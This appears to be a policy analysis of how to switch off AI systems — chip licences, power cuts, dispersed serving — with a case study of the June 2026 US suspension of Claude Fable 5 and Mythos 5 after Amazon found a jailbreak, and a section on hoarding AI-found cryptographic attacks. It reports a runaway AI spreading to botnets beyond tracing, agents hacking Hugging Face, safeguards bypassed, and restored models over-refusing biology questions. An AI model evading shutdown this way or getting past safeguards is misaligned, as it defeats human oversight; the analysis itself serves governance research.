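An operating licence would let someone switch off a chip without entering the building. In one design that Ansari describes, engineers would build thousands of small security circuits into the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each circuit would hold a usage allowance that shrank as the chip worked. If the allowance ran out before a new licence with a valid cryptographic signature arrived, the circuit would disable its logic and the chip would stop working properly. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

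The holder of the signing key could turn chips off by no longer issuing licences, so the delay would depend on how long each licence lasts. If licences lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly over the month, chips would stop after 15 days on average and the last ones after 30. Daily licences would stop all chips within a day, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and research laboratories just as quickly. If licences allowed a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed period of use, an owner who expected a cutoff could leave chips idle and save their allowance for an important task.

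Another design would reduce a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. This is gentler on legitimate users, who could at least save their work, but it is a weak cutoff because 1% of a large cluster is still more than enough for a single hacking run.

None of this helps with chips that lack the necessary circuits. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature, or five and a half to eight years in total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. A year later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave controls built into hardware its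 lowest readiness grade, for technology without a working prototype.

Even if the add-on works, an owner who plans to defy a cutoff won't let engineers install it beforehand. Retrofitting can therefore cover cooperative countries quickly and still miss the chips that matter most. Attackers with physical access might also extract secret keys or bypass the circuits. Many governments would refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could turn off. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to approve licences, but no one has worked out such a system in detail.

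A licence also applies to a chip, whatever model the chip is running. Withholding the licence would stop both a dangerous agent and a medical research project, unless the licence covered only approved software.

### The power supply

Cutting the electricity needs no special chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. An operator can disconnect an entire data centre from its main and backup supplies. Outsiders can check this from the site's power use, or perhaps with thermal imaging, as long as they know about any generators on the premises. Or the operator can unplug only the AI chips and leave everything else running. Inspectors or cameras can confirm that too, because AI chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment, and chips stacked on a table are clearly not in use.

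Unplugging a whole site is a serious problem when the building also houses ordinary computing, because the same switch might cut off a bank's payments or a hospital's records. Scher and Thiergart therefore stress the importance of keeping AI chips apart from other computing. Barnett and Scher add that some AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities, where foreign monitors would struggle to get any access.

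With the operator's help, disconnection could take minutes. Without it, an electricity company can cut the outside supply, but the site's backup generators will take over until they run out of fuel. To stop them sooner, someone must enter the building or persuade the staff to shut them down. Barnett and Scher ask whether data centres have several independent means of shutdown, which seems sensible to establish before an emergency. The legal question they raise about presidential powers is also harder here, since a power cut can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The weights survive on storage drives, so the model can be restarted when the power returns.

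Cutting the power to an AI system also requires knowing where it is running. The appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers both an AI system acting on its own outside its developer's control and a criminal using AI for a large cyberattack. In the first case, responders must start by finding the system's hardware, perhaps by tracing its internet address. Shutting it down is fairly simple if it has reached only a few data centres. But if it has spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of machines hijacked without their owners' knowledge, tracing every copy may be effectively impossible.

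For a system that has spread this far, the appendix suggests research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons. It is unclear whether any of these would work, and all of them would do great damage. Preventing the spread looks far less damaging. Identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms would make it harder for a runaway system to obtain chips or money. Consistent with this, the paper gives controls at data centres its highest readiness grade and controls on consumer computers its lowest.

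### Many small sites

Ord observes that serving, unlike training, can run at many smaller sites. This is because of how the chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart explain that large-scale training links thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. Efficient serving can use groups of a few dozen to a few hundred chips. The links within each group must be fast, but the groups hardly need to communicate with each other because they can answer different requests. An operator with 10,000 chips could therefore put 100 at each of 100 sites and lose little. Each site would use roughly 100 to 200 kilowatts, which wouldn't attract much attention in a city.

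Training is also easier than serving to recognise from outside, because power use can jump when thousands of chips start or pause together. During the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, it changed by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Serving thousands of requests produces a smoother pattern. Scher and Thiergart warn that operators can disguise such signs at moderate cost, so they are not dependable evidence of either training or serving. Still, a hundred sites with steady power use are likely to be harder to spot than one site where it keeps jumping.

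Some plans for halting AI would deliberately leave serving alone. Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on network speed that would, for example, let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. This would block efficient large-scale training but still let the chips answer text requests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which could include hardware that shuts down large clusters, remotely or automatically, when they exceed a threshold. A hundred small serving sites could each stay below that threshold. Governments that built these systems would be well placed to prevent the training of the next model but would still struggle to switch off the current one.

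The contrast between training and serving is narrowing. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. If this works for much larger models, training, like serving, will become hard to find.

Serving can be spread even more widely than across small data centres. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari describes networks that divide a single request among machines in different places. A national order to one operator would then affect only part of the work. Passing each calculation between distant machines is slow, so these networks are a poor choice for a large team of agents on a deadline. The delay matters less to someone with one task and plenty of time.

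A hosted model's provider can stop serving it everywhere, even if the hardware is dispersed, because the provider knows where all its sites are. Dispersal matters when an authority has to find the hardware without the operator's help, which is the usual situation with copied weights. In that case, serving is harder to cut than training. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make advanced chips. A registered chip could later help to prove its location by answering signals from known servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years to set up and maintain such a network. The network would locate only chips equipped to answer, and chips that have already been smuggled may not be.

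### Time lost before the switch

The switches themselves are mostly quick. The total delay is longer:

delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to cut

Nearly all of the delay in cutting off a single account comes before the cut itself. An authority also has less time to interrupt serving than training. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and a half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, so an inspector who arrives in the second month may still be in time. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, so an authority that needed four days to notice and respond would have been too late.

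Providers can in principle detect unusual use by their customers fairly well, because they count every token, but it is harder to tell what the tokens were for. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, but some approved customers can arrange for it to retain no data. Google keeps such logs for 90 days in general and 60 days for certain highly capable models. The logs help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they speed up a cutoff only if a person or automated system examines them during the attack. When a company uses a model internally, there may be no outside party monitoring that use.

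Decisions can take longer still. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still considering the companies' answers about that hack and others, and that formal investigations could begin that month. This suggests that establishing what happened can take months, even when the companies are known and answering questions. But the Commission was examining past conduct, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast it would act on an ongoing danger.

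Decisions also take longer when a false alarm would do more harm. Barnett and Scher ask how an authority should balance the risk of acting needlessly against the risk of missing a real danger. This is easy for a single account, because the provider can suspend it on suspicion and restore it the next morning. An official asked to cut power to a data centre that also handles a bank's payments will want much better evidence. Gathering that evidence takes time, and an uncooperative operator has a strong incentive to delay it.

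## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Records from officials, reporters and users are detailed enough to time parts of the delay separately.

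### Release and warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that might help a hacker, including many that were probably harmless.

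Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked it to.

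Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

### The ninety-minute deadline

The 90 minutes that several reports say Anthropic had to comply came from a phone call, not from the government's written order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the call came at 1 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. The caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no details. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm with the models still running. The written order came nearly three hours later, at 5:21 pm by Anthropic's account.

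Nolan (2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*) also got the figure for the deadline from a source familiar with Anthropic. The deadline may well have been real, but the evidence for it comes only from the company's side, as does the claim that the call came without earlier warning. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the problem (*They screwed us*, 2026).

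In both accounts, the government first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and the models stayed online until the government used a legal power. A provider can switch off a hosted model quickly, but it may not agree that there is any danger.

### From order to cutoff

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, it said, the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That explanation is plausible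 for a service that the company says had reached hundreds of millions of people.

Willison (2026), a software developer, independently recorded the time of the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:57 pm Eastern, and the next request failed at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message included instructions to try Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

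The government took roughly a day to decide, counting from Jassy's conversation with Bessent, and Anthropic took less than five hours to carry out the order. The technical work may have been much quicker. Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still arguing with the administration after they learned that the order was coming, which may have taken up some of the evening.

The cutoff was partial even at the top of Anthropic's model range. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* cites a Bloomberg report that some Glasswing organisations could still use Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had introduced in April.

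Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the Commerce Department had never before used the Act's power over emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and export rules don't control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice that the law requires. Anthropic complied that evening under threat of criminal and civil penalties, so its compliance is weak evidence of what a court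 would have allowed.

### The dispute over the danger

In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also acted because they suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

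Officials also regarded Mythos as more dangerous than anything else on sale. One told Axios that other models were no threat to national security because none surpassed Mythos. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. In principle this is a reasonable use of a cutoff, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems.

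In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the evidence and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lutnick did name a general risk, so the complaint is fair only if it refers to technical evidence. Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and said that a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic did support a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

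Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements can be true, but they reflect a disagreement about risk. Anthropic was defending its model against the jailbreak that Amazon had found, while the officials seem to have worried more about what the next jailbreak might make possible.

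### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 named US institutions, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because it had few enough users to list by name.

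The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

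The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users still get an answer. In effect, a permanent restriction on one kind of request replaced a temporary ban on the whole model.

### What other models could already do

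Anthropic tested part of the capability gap between Fable 5 and the models still available by giving them the problems from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic lists eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

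On these problems, then, the margin was close to zero. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm could have got the same help from Opus 4.8 a minute later. The government could also have ordered the withdrawal of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, since US companies host both, but it could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, which is an open-weight model.

Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but there is some outside support for it. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said Amazon's findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally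 ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. The four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

The published comparison doesn't include success rates or the number of attempts, which could matter a lot. If Fable 5 finds a certain flaw every time and a weaker model finds it in 2% of attempts, both can find it, but the user of the weaker model needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of success. That user can make up for the missing model by paying for more serving-time compute.

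The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. Anthropic says that no other model matches Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that unlocked all of its hacking ability would have given users a large advantage over what other models offered, and the order would have removed that advantage. The government had grounds to worry about such a jailbreak, but the one Amazon found was weak evidence that a full jailbreak existed.

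### Access ended, but the compute remained

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its chips, so the hardware that had been serving Fable 5 could serve Opus 4.8 the same night. The weights also stayed on the company's servers, which is why Fable 5 could return a day after the government lifted the controls.

As reported, the order also restricted who could use the models but did not ban running them. US citizens at Anthropic could apparently have kept using Mythos 5 internally, with as much serving-time compute as the company chose to provide. If the danger had come from a large internal project like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the order would not have stopped it.

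The suspension is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours if the provider is subject to its laws and obeys. This is the case in the top row of the opening section's table, where the cost of running a model hardly matters. Nobody reduced the compute available for each task, and Amazon's findings can't have depended on a huge amount of compute if Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Testing the claim about serving-time compute would have meant leaving Fable 5 online with a much smaller token budget and measuring which attacks it could still complete.

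Anthropic rationed Fable 5 after its return. Subscribers on several plans could at first use up to half their weekly allowance on it, and the company planned to charge separately for use after 7 July. The rationing limited a customer's total use but not the compute for a single task.

### Effects on users

Security teams had the clearest complaint. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the suspension left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). More than a hundred security and technology executives signed an open letter making much the same argument. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using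 Fable 5.

These statements come from people with a stake in the matter, and they include no measurements of lost work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their software might face interruptions, and advised them to find every tool that called the model. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The research company Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited for that reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on how the suspension affected demand. Cutting off a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do far more damage.

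Some users also complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

Commentators expected the order to push customers towards open-weight models, which no government could switch off in the same way. Investors seem to have agreed. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, rose by more than 30% the following Monday after it released GLM-5.2.

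The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* reports each company's share of the tokens that users submitted there. The last row below adds up the shares of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
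| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese companies together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Anthropic did lose about three percentage points after the suspension, and its traffic fell while the platform's overall traffic grew. But the five Chinese companies together gained no share. Z.ai rose while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent fell, so much of its gain may have come from customers switching between Chinese models. The zeros are also misleading, since the article's daily figures show that an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or 1% to 2% of the total.

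The daily figures are also evidence against the suspension being the main cause. On the three days after the cutoff, GLM-5.1 handled 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, less than before. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was below the earlier average too. Z.ai's traffic rose sharply only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared on the platform. GLM-5.2 was a good new model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would have attracted customers even without the suspension.

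OpenRouter's figures may understate the move to open-weight models, because they leave out anyone who responded to the order by downloading a model and running it on their own chips.

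## Outputs that remain useful after the compute is gone

A cutoff stops a model from doing new work, but users keep what it has already produced. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, users still had the code it had written for them and any list of flaws it had found in their software. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends partly on how long such outputs stay useful without further computation.

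### Lasting, perishable and dependent outputs

Proofs, designs, software and scientific findings can outlast the compute used to produce them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, after about 41 days of work with Claude. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the proof also exists in a computer-checkable form, 17 million lines long, and that the maintainers of the checking program confirmed it a day later. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if nobody runs Claude again, just as they can rely on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Software also runs without the model that wrote it, but someone has to revise it when the systems around it change.

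Knowledge of a flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody repairs or abandons the flawed system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

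Anthropic published code that demonstrates the attack. Anyone who receives such code can run it and see whether it recovers keys, as the cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out. Running it does not require Mythos. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, so the attack is still correct but no longer has a target. Withdrawal was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK.

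Dependent outputs, such as agents' actions, live monitoring and advice on a changing situation, stop when the compute stops. In June, security teams that had been using Mythos to test their defences lost access to it. They kept their earlier results but could run no more tests.

A single job can produce outputs that stay useful for different lengths of time. An agent that breaks into a company's network might steal documents, which its operator can keep for good, and a password, which works until the company changes it. The agent can no longer react to the company's security staff once someone cuts its compute.

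### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered that some of the cryptographic methods securing internet traffic are weaker than experts had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods themselves, so they have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

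Neither the US government nor the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have named the affected algorithms or said whether the attacks break them completely or only weaken them (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The findings are separate from papers Anthropic had already published on a theoretical attack against two post-quantum methods.

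The two companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods and discovery dates secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They could go further and shut the models down, which would prevent those models from improving the attacks or finding more weaknesses but would not erase people's knowledge of the existing attacks.

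According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. That instruction can only slow the accumulation of such results, not remove any that already exist.

Knowledge of the findings has already spread beyond the two companies. They told the US government, which told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that Cloudflare had also received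 a briefing. How much detail any of them received is not public.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out conditions for reversing an AI agent's action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state and be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the result. The paper is about agents that change files and databases, but the last condition applies equally to a discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI would not meet it even if they deleted every file about the weaknesses.

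Even a vague warning can help an adversary. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory urging operators of sensitive networks to move to post-quantum methods. The advisory listed algorithms to look for, and from that list the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) relays a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be.

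The target remains unconfirmed. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved methods a decade earlier, so its absence from the advisory was weak evidence. If Valsorda is right, though, rival researchers now know that a model has found something and roughly where to look for it.

Adversaries may well find the same flaws. Johnson's account implies that both companies discovered them independently, which suggests that a third capable laboratory could too. The companies argue that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but their separate discoveries support the argument. A cutoff that covered only US companies might delay rediscovery without preventing it.

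Running an attack may require no AI. The HAWK attack takes a few hours on a single server, according to Birch. The December attack could cost much more to run. Valsorda suggests that when officials denied an "immediate and widespread threat", they may have meant that few organisations could afford to run it. According to int08h, it might depend on a huge table that an attacker would compute once. Such a table would be another stockpiled output, slow to produce but quick to reuse, and an attacker might compute it on ordinary processors, which a cutoff of AI chips would not affect.

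### A simple model of a stockpile

A stockpile is useful after a cutoff only if it contains what its owner turns out to need and if those outputs still work. A simple model multiplies the two:

worth after a cutoff = f × v

Here f is the share of later needs that the owner foresaw and prepared for, and v is the share of the prepared outputs that are still valid when the owner needs them. A worth of 1 means the stockpile meets every need. For lasting outputs, v stays close to 1 and the main limit is foresight. For perishable outputs, v falls over time. For dependent outputs, f is close to zero because nobody can prepare a reply to a message that a victim or defender hasn't written yet.

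Suppose a criminal group wants to attack 50 companies. Before a cutoff, it uses AI to find a flaw in the software of 40 of them, so f is 0.8. Defenders then repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, so v is 0.8^t after t months. After six months v is 0.26, and the stockpile still works against 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.21 of the companies, or about 10. After a year it works against about three.

The model counts every need equally, so it can understate the danger of a stockpile. An attacker who cares about only one company might save ten flaws in its systems. If each flaw has a 26% chance of remaining usable after six months and repairs are independent, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − (1 − 0.26)^10, or about 95%. One software update may repair several flaws at once, which would lower the figure.

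A weakness in a common encryption method requires much less foresight than a flaw in one company's software, because the method protects many systems and f can be high even if the attacker hasn't chosen a target. How fast v falls depends on what the method is used for.

Some systems use these methods to prove identity. According to int08h, Google plans to have its Chrome browser stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. If the weakness affects P-256, an attacker who can forge the authorities' signatures will no longer be able to deceive Chrome from that date, but might still deceive other software.

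Other systems use the methods to keep messages secret, and replacing the methods protects only future messages. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Anyone who recorded a vulnerable message in 2026 can keep it until they are able to read it, whatever methods the sender has adopted since. For these recorded messages v doesn't fall, though many of the secrets in them will lose value with age.

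Whitehouse told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, which limits how much new traffic an attacker could read. But Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, and US and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). An attacker who knows the weakness could therefore still have some targets for another four years.

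### Hoarding before a cutoff

If a government announces a cutoff in advance, hospitals and businesses can finish urgent work, save what they need and switch to other tools, but an attacker can use the same period to stockpile outputs. Longer notice therefore disrupts legitimate users less but makes the cutoff less effective.

The HAWK attack shows roughly how much notice matters. It took 60 hours, so a user with one day's notice could not have started and finished such a project in time. With 30 days' notice, the same user could complete 12 of them one after another for about $1.2 million, or more by running several at once. In June, less than five hours passed between the US order and the end of access to Fable 5, which left almost no time for hoarding but also almost no time for other users to prepare.

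There is little direct evidence that people hoard AI outputs before a cutoff. The closest parallel is the adversaries that the NSA describes, who pay to store data now for an uncertain benefit later. However, they collect material in the hope of gaining an ability, while someone hoarding AI outputs saves results because they expect to lose the ability to produce more.

People with a lot at stake can respond quickly to a warning. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive for nearly 17 years, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the NSA's advisory. This is weak evidence about hoarding, because the timing may have been a coincidence and moving coins takes far less work than building a stockpile of research.

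Hoarders would also have to check what they produced. Besides the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. A user who spent a 30-day notice period generating results like this might have many of them without knowing which to trust. Software flaws and formal proofs are much easier to check because a computer can test them. These tasks also gain the most from serving-time compute, so hoarding probably works best where a cutoff would otherwise remove the most ability. Hoarders can reduce the need for foresight by saving outputs as training data for another model.

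A provider could reduce hoarding by capping each customer's usage at its previous level during the notice period. Hospitals could then continue their normal work, while a rush of new projects would exceed the cap. The cap would do little to stop hoarding by customers who were already heavy users or by the provider's own staff.

Deadlines can also bring an attack forward. Chrome's announcement gives website owners time to replace their keys, but anyone who can exploit P-256 also learns from it when part of that ability will expire. Officials faced a similar problem with the December weaknesses. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), they had to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Bitcoin fell sharply that week, cybersecurity shares soared, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

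### Defenders and attackers

A cutoff might hurt defenders more than attackers, because repairing systems takes continuing work and storing a flaw does not. In the criminal group example, suppose defenders had been using AI to repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, and losing it halves their pace. The table shows the value of the group's stockpile in each case.

| Months after the cutoff | Defenders repair 20% a month | Defenders repair 10% a month |
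|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 41% | 58% |
| 6 | 21% | 43% |
| 12 | 5% | 23% |

After a year, the stockpile is worth about four times as much if defenders have lost their AI as it is if they have kept it. The cutoff sets the attackers back in both columns, assuming that with AI they could have kept finding new flaws and attacked all 50 companies. If the attackers have a substitute for the model they lost and the defenders don't, the cutoff helps the attackers.

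Industry and government statements support the view that defenders have much to lose. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries had advised organisations to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). These statements don't measure how much slower repairs would be without AI, and several of the letter's signatories sell AI.

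The move to post-quantum cryptography shows how much continuing work defence can require. Valsorda advises operators to list the cryptographic methods each system uses, update their software and replace keys and certificates. Systems that check identity become secure only when they no longer trust any vulnerable key, so a single key that an operator overlooks can let an attacker in.

But much of this work may not depend on the most advanced models. Whitehouse expects people with reputable services and devices to receive the new protection through automatic updates. Google can decide to make Chrome stop trusting old keys. Valsorda's list would be tedious to carry out by hand, but engineers have replaced cryptographic methods without AI before.

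Anthropic writes in its account of its HAWK research that language models now find so many software bugs that people struggle to sort, confirm and repair them. If human work limits repairs, withdrawing AI would slow the discovery of new bugs more than the repair of known ones, and some defenders could catch up. But attackers may have saved a list of the same unrepaired bugs, which would stay useful until those bugs were repaired.

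Attackers also have work left to do once they know of a flaw. The flaw may get them into a network, but they must then explore the network, avoid detection and find what they came for. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Criminals who rely on agents for this work would lose much of their ability in a cutoff, even if they kept a record of every flaw the agents had found.

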